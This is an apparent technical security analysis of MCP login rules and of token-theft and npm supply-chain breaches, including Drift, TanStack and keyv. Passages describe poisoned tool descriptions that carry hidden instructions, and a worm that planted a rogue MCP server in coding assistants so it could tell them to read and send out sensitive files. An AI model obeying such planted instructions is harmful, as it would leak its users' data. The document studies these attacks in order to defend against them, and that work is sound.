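MCP binds each token to an audience, the tool server for which the authorization server issued it. The client must name that tool server in steps 4 and 6, and every tool server must reject tokens meant for another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that this binding depends on the authorization server's support. Clients must name the tool server even without that support, but an authorization server that ignores the name may issue tokens with no audience. A compliant tool server must then confirm in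 some other way that a token was meant for it, or refuse the token.

A proxy also must not forward a client's token. Relay needs a separate token, issued by the calendar company, for its own requests. If it forwarded Desk's token instead, the calendar company might assume that Relay had already checked it, and might log Relay's requests as somebody else's.

Binding a token to one server limits where a thief can use it, but the token is still a bearer token, so the thief can use it at that server.

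### Client metadata documents instead of registration

Relay's attacker began by registering a client, which dynamic client registration lets any program do. The program sends its details to the authorization server and receives a new client ID. The details are the program's own claims, so the ID proves little about who made the program. Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the draft standard that replaces this method, also describes clients that register again every time a user logs in, so the server's list of registrations keeps growing.

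Client ID Metadata Documents, like the one at `https://desk.example/client.json`, base a client's identity on control of a web address. An attacker can copy Desk's ID, but can't add his own website to the return addresses in Desk's file. He can also publish a file on his own domain, so each authorization server has to decide which domains to accept.

The method is weaker for desktop applications, which usually receive the login result at `localhost`, an address on the user's own machine. A malicious program on that machine could use Desk's public ID and wait for the code at the same local address. The authorization server would then receive the right ID and a permitted return address. According to the specification, metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves. It requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the return address and recommends a further warning if the client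 lists only local addresses, but few users will know how to interpret "localhost". A client hosted on a web server could prove its identity more reliably by signing with a private key kept on that server, which MCP allows but doesn't require.

Metadata documents also create a new problem for authorization servers, which have to fetch a document from an address that a stranger supplied. The stranger might supply the address of an internal administration page that only the authorization server can reach, so the server needs to block such addresses.

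### What the July revision added

Much of this was already in place before July 2026. In the example login in the March 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), the tool server was still its own authorization server. By June 2025 the rules also prohibited proxies from forwarding clients' tokens and required proxies to obtain consent for each dynamically registered client.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
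|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for HTTP; dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Metadata that names the authorization server; tokens bound to one tool server |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred; dynamic registration optional |
| July 2026 | Issuer validation; credentials tied to the issuer that supplied them; dynamic registration deprecated |

In the login flow of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from November, the client exchanges the authorization code without first comparing issuers. The July revision added that comparison. It also made smaller changes, such as an instruction that clients keep their existing permissions when they request more. Dynamic registration still works with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents, and the maintainers must wait at least twelve months before removing it.

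Under the July revision, servers should also include a name and version in every result they return. Both are still self-reported, as the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) confirms. Eve's server could label every result "Acme Calendar" even after Desk had correctly confirmed during login that it was talking to her domain. To show users where a result came from, a client should display the domain.

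### A correct login to a harmful tool

Invariant's poisoned calculator could have been a remote server that followed every login rule. Desk would have confirmed the server's domain, the user would have logged in and consented, and the token would have worked only at that server. The server would then have sent its tool's description, and the model would have read the hidden instructions in it. The login rules don't cover the text of tool descriptions or of the `instructions` field, in which a server can give the model general guidance on how to use the server.

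The login doesn't cover the server's code. If the provider changes what a tool does, the user's token stays valid and nothing prompts Desk to ask for consent again. When a real calendar server returns an event that an outsider wrote, a correct login shows that the text came from Acme's server, but not that the model can safely read it.

A token with few permissions would limit the damage at the server that accepts it, but it wouldn't stop a poisoned description from directing the model to a tool on another server for which Desk also holds a valid token. In a broad sense, the agent is then a confused deputy too. Consent pages can't easily prevent this, because the user has approved Desk's access to both servers.

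The login gives a malicious server more ways to attack the client, because the server supplies several of the addresses that the client must fetch or open. One address might direct a client running in the cloud to the internal service that provides the machine's cloud credentials. Another might contain a command, which the client would run if it opened the browser through a command shell. MCP's guidance prohibits opening addresses that way.

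### How far servers follow the rules

Many remote MCP servers don't require a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 live remote servers found through security search engines. Of these, 40.55 per cent offered their tools without authentication, 29 per cent used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

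The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They checked each flaw by hand, discarding 54 false alarms. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6 per cent of the servers. Some servers let an anonymous client register any return address, and others accepted client IDs that nobody had registered. In 81 of the 119 cases, the tool server also logged in to another company's service for the user, as Relay did, so the arrangement behind the confused-deputy attack is common.

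The 119 servers aren't typical of all OAuth servers, because the researchers chose only ones that supported dynamic registration, which fewer than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. The study also appeared in May 2026, before the new revision. None of its nine types of flaw is a missing audience or issuer check, so it doesn't show how many servers would accept a token meant for another server, or how many clients are vulnerable to a mix-up attack.

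Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) suggests that servers are slow to adopt new revisions. Its internet scan found 12,520 exposed MCP services in April 2026, and 89.4 per cent of them used the March 2025 revision, which came before the rule that binds tokens to one server. The true share may be lower. Censys mistakenly calls the March 2025 revision the latest, so its scanner may have requested that version. In the old opening handshake, a server replied with the requested version if it supported it, even if it also supported newer ones.

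Software built with the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript toolkit uses the July revision only if its developer turns it on, according to *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the protocol's guide to the toolkit.

Hosting platforms can have more influence than individual developers over whether a server requires a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by the platform Smithery allowed access without a login, while 35 per cent of servers hosted elsewhere did. Smithery puts its own authorization server in front of everything it hosts, so these servers require a login even if their developers never thought about it. The comparison is rough, because the 35 per cent represents only seven servers.

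### Extending OAuth, or separate identities for agents

Designers of these systems disagree about whether OAuth is enough. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) argues that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practice and that agents don't need a fundamentally new model of identity. Companies already have login systems that issue, limit and revoke access, and staff who know how to run them. Agents may work for longer and across more services than earlier software, but OAuth already lets them renew tokens and request further permissions during a task.

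Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an official extension to MCP, is an example of this approach. An employee signs in to the AI application through the company's usual identity provider. When the application needs a tool server, it asks that provider for access. The provider applies the company's policy and issues a signed statement, which the tool server's authorization server checks before issuing its own token. Employees no longer see a consent page for each server, and administrators can approve or withdraw access in one place. A company could also use the extension to enforce a list of approved servers. Descope, which describes the extension in detail, sells a product that supports it.

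CapiscIO takes the opposing view that "Origin is not identity" and proposes separate identities for servers. A domain certificate identifies where a connection ends, but not who operates the server there. Each server would have its own cryptographic identifier and a badge at one of five trust levels. The server would sign the lowest-level badge itself, and certificate authorities would issue the others. Sharif's agent passports would do something similar for both clients and servers.

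Smithery, for example, puts all the servers it hosts under one domain, so a certificate may show only that the client has reached Smithery, not whose server is answering. Local servers have no domain, and a domain can pass to a new owner. An identity separate from the domain could cover all three cases if the client pinned its key.

A similar problem is that OAuth identifies the user and the application, but not the individual agent. One application may run several agents for the same user, with different instructions and tools. If one of them deletes next week's meetings, the calendar's log may show only that Desk did it for this user. Giving each agent its own identity would allow the log to show which one acted, and would let a company withdraw one agent's access without disabling the others.

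In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, could apply to agents, and invited comments. The proposal is closer to Tabata's position than to CapiscIO's, but it sets no rules.

Extending OAuth looks like the better choice for a company connecting its staff to well-known remote services, because the domain usually identifies the provider and the login system already exists. The case for separate identities is stronger for local servers, shared hosting and companies that run many agents. Even there, separate identities would have to work alongside OAuth, because a server that has proved its identity still needs the user's permission to open their calendar.

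## Stolen access tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

MCP's rules limit a token to one server, but a thief can still use it there. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens they had stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, to read hundreds of companies' Salesforce records. Many businesses keep customer contacts and support tickets in Salesforce. Drift connected to it through OAuth, the framework behind MCP's login rules, rather than through MCP itself. Salesloft, a sales-software company, had acquired Drift the year before, according to The Record.

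### From a GitHub account to customers' records

The earliest known point of entry was Salesloft's GitHub account. On its *Trust Center*, Salesloft published the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attackers downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

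It is still unclear how the attackers got into the GitHub account. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that the method was unknown. Mandiant's final summary mentions that the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens, which a program can present instead of a password, but doesn't explain where the tokens came from. These tokens also work for whoever holds them, so the breach may have started with a stolen token too.

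| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest date in Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion |
| 8 August | First known use of the stolen tokens at Salesforce |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in Google Workspace |
| 17 August | Attackers export Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last known use at Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
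| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The usual figure for the size of the breach, 700 organisations, comes from Google's threat intelligence team, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Only 22 had publicly confirmed an impact by early September. The organisations CyberScoop named include Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products. Cyber Daily reports that Tanium, another security company, said the attackers had obtained its credentials from Drift.

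### Why Salesforce accepted the requests

The attackers used genuine tokens. Each customer had approved Drift's connection to its Salesforce account, and the resulting token was valid for reading the data the attackers requested. The token showed that the customer had authorized Drift, but not that Drift was sending the request. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The attackers also didn't need to deceive the chatbot's language model.

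The stolen tokens remained valid even though the attackers made little effort to look like Drift. Some of their software used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", and many requests came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts.

Drift was a valuable target because it held tokens for so many customers. A chatbot that files support tickets at night can't ask each customer to log in again, so it has to store a token for each one. Although each customer had approved only its own connection, anyone who got access to the stored tokens could act for all of them, so even a customer with excellent security could lose data.

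Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched the stolen records for credentials to other systems, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen support cases, where customers sometimes paste credentials. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. The theft from Drift could therefore have led to break-ins at the customers of Drift's customers.

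### Tokens tied to a key

An access token is harder to misuse if its holder must also prove that they have a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes an internet standard for this. If Drift and Salesforce had used it, a request would have worked as follows.

1. When Drift asks for a token, it sends a proof, which is a short message signed with its private key and accompanied by its public key. The authorization server ties the new token to that public key.
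2. Drift signs a fresh proof for every request to Salesforce. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
3. Salesforce checks the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that the public key is the one tied to the token.

A thief who sends the token alone has no proof, so Salesforce rejects the request. A proof made with his own key also fails, because the token is tied to Drift's key. If he signs with his own key but attaches Drift's public key, the signature check fails, as it did for the impostor who claimed to be Acme.

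The thief might also copy one of Drift's own proofs. The copy would work only for a request with the same method and address, and a strict server would limit replays much as MCPS does, by refusing old proofs and repeated identifiers. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a thief who can replay it in time may be able to send it with a different body.

Salesforce would have had to enforce these checks itself. Fett and colleagues warn that a server unaware of DPoP would probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token.

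With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds a private key when it opens its encrypted connection. Drift would present a certificate and sign part of the opening exchange with its private key, and the authorization server would tie the token to that certificate. A thief who connected with his own certificate would be rejected because it wouldn't match the one tied to the token. He could present a copy of Drift's certificate, which isn't secret, but he couldn't complete the exchange without the private key. He also couldn't reuse an old signature, because each one is valid for only one connection. Client certificates are awkward for browser-based applications, which is one reason DPoP exists. A service like Drift, which has its own servers, could in principle use either.

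### An intruder on the machine with the key

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls the replay of stolen tokens the central issue in the attack and presents DPoP as a control that prevents it. Okta has a commercial interest because it sells login software that supports DPoP, but the claim is sound when a thief has only the token.

The Drift attackers also had access to Drift's AWS environment. According to Mandiant's summary, they took secrets stored in environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. If Drift had kept its private key among those settings, the attackers could have copied it along with the tokens. They could then have signed valid DPoP proofs or opened mutual TLS connections from their own computers.

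Drift could have kept the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controlled the machine could still have used the device to sign. With DPoP, he could have used the resulting proofs on the same machine or sent them to another. He could even have stockpiled proofs with future dates, unless the server required each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that it had chosen. With mutual TLS, he could have connected from his own computer and used the device only to sign the opening exchange. But unless he had stockpiled proofs, he would have needed continued access to Drift's systems to get new signatures, which would have given defenders a better chance of finding him and cutting him off.

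Another gap involves refresh tokens, which the attackers also stole. A client uses them to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. If the client has its own credentials at the authorization server, as services like Drift usually do, DPoP relies on those credentials instead of tying the refresh token to the client's key. An intruder with both the refresh token and the client's secret could therefore request a new access token and tie it to their own key. Mandiant's summary doesn't list the secrets the attackers took, so it's hard to say whether they could have done this.

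### Other defences against the actual timeline

Cloudflare published a detailed log of the attack, so other measures can be tested against what the attackers did. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the following days they listed the types of records, counted them, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

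**Short lifetimes.** An access token that lasted an hour would have expired long before the export, but the attackers could have obtained another if they had a usable refresh token. Cloudflare has since started replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. About four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login and the export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65 per cent chance of interrupting them. But they might have worked faster, or stolen the new secret from Drift if they still had access to it. The export took three minutes, and no practical lifetime is short enough to rule out an export that quick.

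**Narrow permissions.** A token that let Drift create new support cases without reading old ones would have prevented this theft, though Drift may have needed more access for some of its features. A read-only token wouldn't have helped, because the attackers only needed to read. Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Companies also had to consider every service they had connected. Elastic found its Salesforce records untouched, but the attackers may have had access to one of its email accounts through a separate integration, Drift Email.

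**Network restrictions** have the best evidence, because they stopped the attack at Okta. The attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, and Salesforce refused it because the request came from an address outside the range Okta allowed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the restrictions also protected Okta that autumn, when attackers stole Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer-management software.

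Before the attack, Salesloft had published the IP addresses that Drift used, so other customers could have set the same limit. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual and every supplier involved has to support it. The allowed range also has to be narrow. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's account from a machine at AWS, where Drift also ran, so a rule that admitted all of AWS would have let them in. Even a narrow rule would have admitted an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers, though these attackers didn't do so, at least in Okta's case.

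Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse and three days after the attackers exported data from Cloudflare. This prevented further use of those tokens but could not protect the data that the attackers had already copied.

The first round of revocations was also too narrow. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they weren't affected. On 28 August Google confirmed that nearly three weeks earlier the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. Customers who had connected services with API keys had to replace the keys themselves. Faster revocation would have required someone to notice the intrusion sooner, and by August the attackers had been active at Salesloft for more than four months.

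### Context AI and Vercel, 2026

A similar breach occurred in 2026. Context AI, a start-up, offered an online office suite in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the company's AWS environment in March and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder apparently used one of those tokens to access the Google Workspace of Vercel, the cloud company that also runs skills.sh. Both companies have confirmed that the two incidents are linked.

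At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context AI's office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, though Vercel itself wasn't a customer. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could then read some customers' environment variables, which can contain passwords and keys for other services. Vercel had stored the variables that customers marked as "sensitive" in a way that prevents anyone from reading them back, and it reports the theft only of unmarked variables.

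Hundreds of other people across many organisations had used the same Context AI application, so their tokens may have been at risk too. Context AI shut down the affected service after the March intrusion, but only learned of the likely token theft in April, partly from Vercel. Shutting down a service doesn't cancel tokens that a thief has already copied. The user, an administrator or the issuing company has to revoke them.

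Drift's customers had chosen to connect it to their company records, but one employee's consent was enough to expose Vercel. Context AI says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access. If Vercel had let employees connect only approved applications to their work accounts, Google could have refused the request at the consent page, and Context AI would not have held a Vercel token that could be stolen.

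## Malware with a valid signature: the TanStack compromise of May 2026

The Drift attackers used stolen tokens to read data, but a stolen token can also let an attacker publish software under somebody else's name with a valid signature. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. In about six minutes, an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own release system.

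### Signing without a stored key

TanStack's packages carry signatures from Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Publishers have to guard an ordinary signing key for years, but a Sigstore private key exists only briefly, which is why the method is called "keyless" signing. For a package built on GitHub, signing works as follows.

1. A maintainer merges a change, and GitHub starts the project's release workflow on one of its machines.
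2. The job gets an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow and branch the job belongs to.
3. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
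4. The job calculates the package's hash, writes a provenance attestation that contains it, signs the attestation and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time.

The log lets a client check a signature long after the certificate has expired. Suppose a certificate is valid from 12:00 to 12:10 and the log dates the signature to 12:03. A client that checks the package months later can see that the job signed it while the certificate was valid.

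The job also uses an identity token to upload the package. Under npm's trusted publishing, a maintainer names the workflow that may release a package, and npm accepts GitHub's identity token from that workflow instead of a password. The project therefore doesn't need a long-lived publishing token that someone could steal. But anyone who obtains the short-lived token can publish until it expires.

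### What the attestation shows

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation of a malicious TanStack package. Kurmi works at StepSecurity, a company that detected the attack. The attestation correctly identifies the repository (`TanStack/router`), the workflow (`release.yml`), the branch (`main`), the builder (a machine hosted by GitHub) and the exact run.

The signature and attestation together show that a job in that workflow signed for a package with a particular hash. GitHub confirms the job's identity, but the job supplies the hash, so any code that obtains the job's token can get a valid attestation for any file. The attestation doesn't show that the workflow's publishing step made the package or that a maintainer wanted to release it.

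Checking attestations does protect against impostors, because someone who uploads a fake TanStack package from another account can't produce an attestation that names TanStack's repository. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the project that defines the attestation's format, considers this check effective against dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an impostor package and hopes that other people's software will install it.

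### From a pull request to a signed release

TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote a postmortem on the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it in full. He traces the attack to a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can submit to an open-source project.

The attacker opened the pull request that morning. A workflow that measured the size of TanStack's packages built the proposed code automatically, before anyone had reviewed it. That workflow couldn't publish anything, but it and the release workflow shared a cache, which stores downloaded components to save time on later builds. The attacker's code put altered files in the cache. At 11:31 UTC the attacker edited the pull request so that it no longer changed anything and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

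At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix. The release workflow started, restored the cache and ran the attacker's files. These files took the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. TanStack's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages were on npm by 19:20. A second merge led to another set at 19:26.

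Fulcio issued the certificates because GitHub's tokens were genuine, and npm accepted the uploads for the same reason. The attacker didn't steal a long-lived npm token or change the release workflow. A client that checked the signature, repository and workflow would have found all three correct.

The malware stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm from any machine that installed a malicious version, then used them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. It is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, from the Shai-Hulud family. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

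An outside researcher reported the malicious packages to TanStack at about 19:50. The project had no alert of its own for unexpected releases. Linsley thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### Did SLSA Build Level 3 fail?

SLSA grades build systems by how far users can trust their attestations. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that authenticates its provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing secrets out of the builds' reach. Kurmi's report and several others described the malicious packages as carrying valid Level 3 attestations. If they were right, malware had passed one of the stricter standards for building software.

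The SLSA project replies that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires the build platform to prevent a build from planting false entries in another build's cache, accessing the platform's secrets or influencing the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack did all three.

SLSA has the better argument about the level. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces names the builder but doesn't contain a level, so the user has to know what that builder guarantees. GitHub's ordinary build machines don't guarantee isolation, although developers can reach Level 3 on GitHub by using a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own.

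The standard had a rule against cache poisoning before the attack, and that rule closely describes what happened. This makes the reply more credible, although the project can always say after a compromise that the platform was never at Level 3. TanStack's postmortem also concludes that the attack needed every one of its steps, so an isolated cache would have stopped it.

Level 3 would not stop malicious code that gets into the release build another way, such as in a component the project chose to use. According to SLSA, an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes. TanStack's users could not have protected themselves by requiring Level 3 either. The genuine releases came from the same builder, so a client with that rule would have rejected them too.

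Kurmi also writes that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, not whether the pipeline was working as intended. The dispute is therefore mostly about the label, since both sides agree that a valid attestation does not prove a package is safe. That shared view matters more than the label to someone deciding whether to install the package.

Other evidence distinguished the malicious releases from legitimate ones. Both workflow runs ended in failure. The first failed eight seconds after npm received the packages, too late for npm to reject them for that reason. But an automatic alert could have reached the maintainers within minutes. The packages also looked odd. In Kurmi's example, the unpacked size rose from 0.87 to 3.2 megabytes, mostly because of one large file that wasn't in the package's own file list.

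### Axios: a missing attestation

Six weeks earlier, on 31 March, an attacker had compromised Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Wright's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* puts its downloads at more than 100 million a week. The attacker obtained a maintainer's publishing credentials and released two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4.

Datadog Security Labs found that the genuine version 1.14.0 had come through trusted publishing, whereas the attacker published directly from the compromised account. The malicious versions had no provenance, according to VentureBeat. A client could have caught 1.14.1 by rejecting any version without provenance if the package's previous version had it. The same rule would have caught 0.30.4 only if earlier releases in that older series had provenance. npm didn't enforce such a rule. The first infection came 89 seconds after release, and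 npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

Accounts differ on how far Axios had adopted trusted publishing. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) noted in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that the project still had an open request to adopt it. Software Improvement Group reports that Axios had adopted it but had left a long-lived npm token in its publishing workflow. If so, trusted publishing gave little protection, because npm still accepted the token.

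Willison also suggests checking whether an npm version has a matching release on GitHub. The malicious versions had none, which he considers a useful warning sign. The check is easy, but it would also flag some legitimate projects that publish to npm without making a GitHub release.

### keyv: malicious source, genuine build

In August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library for caching data with roughly 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how the attacker put malicious code straight into the main branch and made a release. The build worked as it should, unlike at Axios, where the attacker bypassed it, and TanStack, where the attacker corrupted it. GitHub built and signed the package, and npm published it with valid provenance.

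Isolation wouldn't have helped, because the malware was already in the source code. The attestation correctly identified the repository it came from.

The worm then spread from keyv to other maintainers' packages. Counts vary with the date and the unit. OX Security counted more than 440 packages, the SC Media article more than 1,280, and Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* 2,225 package versions. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

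### How the worms reached agents

AI applications and tool servers are built from packages like these. Kurmi's list of packages infected in the May wave includes the client libraries of the AI company Mistral, the Python package `guardrails-ai`, agent software from the automation company UiPath, and MCP packages such as `nextmove-mcp`. The malware also added itself to the settings of Claude Code so it would run again after a restart.

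Another worm, in February 2026, had already used packages to connect agents to a hostile tool server. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages that imitated popular developer tools. Once installed, they added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding assistants, so the user didn't have to choose it. The server gave the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send out their contents, much as Invariant's calculator did.

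In June a variant called Hades attacked Python packages on PyPI. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1069* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of `instructor-mcp` on 8 June. The code ran as soon as a program imported the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1072* (2026) describes the same attack on `openai-mcp`. According to SecurityWeek, releases in this wave had no matching releases on GitHub, so Willison's check could have flagged them.

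The August wave reached the official MCP Registry. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) describes an entry, for a server called V.A.P.E., that linked to a PyPI package and a GitHub repository. The package was clean, but the repository contained settings files that ran the malware when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code or the code editor VS Code. A signature on the package would have been valid, but it wouldn't have covered the repository.

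### What other measures would have changed

The table compares five measures, assuming that publishers and clients had actually used them.

| Would it have protected users? | Axios | TanStack | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing releases without the usual provenance | Yes, for version 1.14.1 | No | No |
| Isolated builds | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing the package with an independent build | Yes | Yes | No |
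| Approval of each release with a second factor | If the attacker lacked the second factor | Probably | If the attacker held only the GitHub account |
| Waiting three days before installing | Yes | Probably | Probably |

GitHub has since closed the route the TanStack attacker used. It reports that since June 2026 it has stopped less trusted workflows from altering the cache they share with other workflows. Its standard step for fetching code also refuses outsiders' code by default in the type of workflow TanStack used, though developers can turn that protection off.

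An independent build can reveal malware that isn't in the public source. Another party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. This comparison would have exposed the extra files at TanStack, but it requires a reproducible build, one that gives identical output every time, and many projects don't have one. It would have missed the malware at keyv because both builds would have contained it.

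TanStack's postmortem identifies the lack of review for individual releases as a weakness of trusted publishing. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses this by holding each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The attacker could then have used a stolen identity token to queue the malicious packages but not to release them. The feature is optional, and approvers still have to notice that something is wrong. Requiring approval would also slow down a worm. In an attack later in May, one compromised account released 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026).

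For keyv, requiring a second person to review each source change would have been more direct. Under SLSA's separate levels for source code, a repository can supply signed evidence of that review. If clients had required this evidence along with the build's attestation, an attacker with only one maintainer's account would have needed someone else to approve the code.

Waiting before installing a new version is probably the easiest of these measures for a user to adopt. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices. OpenAI had begun to introduce a minimum age for new packages, but those two devices didn't yet have the settings that would have prevented the download. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for routine updates that its update tool, Dependabot, proposes, but exempted security fixes.

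Waiting before installing a new package gives automated scanners time to find malware, so detection doesn't depend only on the first people to install it. One scanner flagged the malicious Axios release within six minutes. Three days may not always be enough. OX Security found that two infected packages in the August wave stayed on npm for that long. The February worm also delayed its second stage for 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines, which makes it harder to catch by watching what a new package does. A client that waits before updating a tool server also has to apply the same wait to the components that the server installs.

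The public log couldn't have prevented any of these releases, but it could have helped TanStack discover them, because it recorded the malicious packages' signatures. New entries under TanStack's name wouldn't have looked suspicious by themselves, since every merge could lead to a genuine release. A monitor would have had to compare the entries with the workflow's results to find that the publishing step had never run. In the Axios case, the log would have had no entry for the malicious versions, so a maintainer would have had to watch npm instead.

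### Revoking a release

Revocation works differently when nobody keeps a signing key. The certificates for TanStack's malicious packages expired within minutes, but the signatures remain valid because the log records that they were made before the certificates expired. Revoking the certificates later would have no effect. A client that can still get a malicious package and checks only its signature would accept it today.

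Somebody therefore has to withdraw the packages themselves. npm doesn't let a publisher remove a version that other packages depend on, which ruled out deletion by TanStack for nearly all of the affected versions. TanStack marked them as deprecated and asked npm's security team to remove them, which added hours of delay. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists every affected version in machine-readable form, so a client can reject them by version number even if a copy survives elsewhere.

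OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it signs its applications with long-lived certificates. The malware had reached code repositories that contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, including its coding agent, Codex. An attacker with those certificates might have been able to pass off a fake application as OpenAI's. But revoking them immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of the genuine applications. OpenAI gave Mac users about a month, until 12 June, to install versions signed with a new certificate. In the meantime, it arranged to block new notarizations under the old one. Notarization is a security check, and macOS blocks applications that haven't passed it by default. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had signed malware with its certificates.

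## A fixed version that kept changing: Corelight's study of tool servers

A user who worries about malicious updates can fix a tool server at one release. In November 2026, the network-security company Corelight reported that this can fail without anyone noticing. On an administrator's workstation in its lab, the configuration fixed one server at a single release, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the packages that a program takes from other publishers. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for JSON Web Tokens (a common format for access tokens) and the MCP toolkit.

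Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that James Lagermann, Corelight's director of technical alliances, found the changes. They appear to have been ordinary updates, but a harmful update could have arrived in the same way. In one week, the workstation's tool servers connected more than 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems, and any code in the servers' dependencies runs with the same access as the servers.

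### How the launcher chose the packages

The AI assistants on the workstation started their servers with uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it from one line of configuration. Each line named an exact version, release tag or Git commit. For one community server, uvx built the environment as follows.

1. It fetched the named release of the server, which was always the same.
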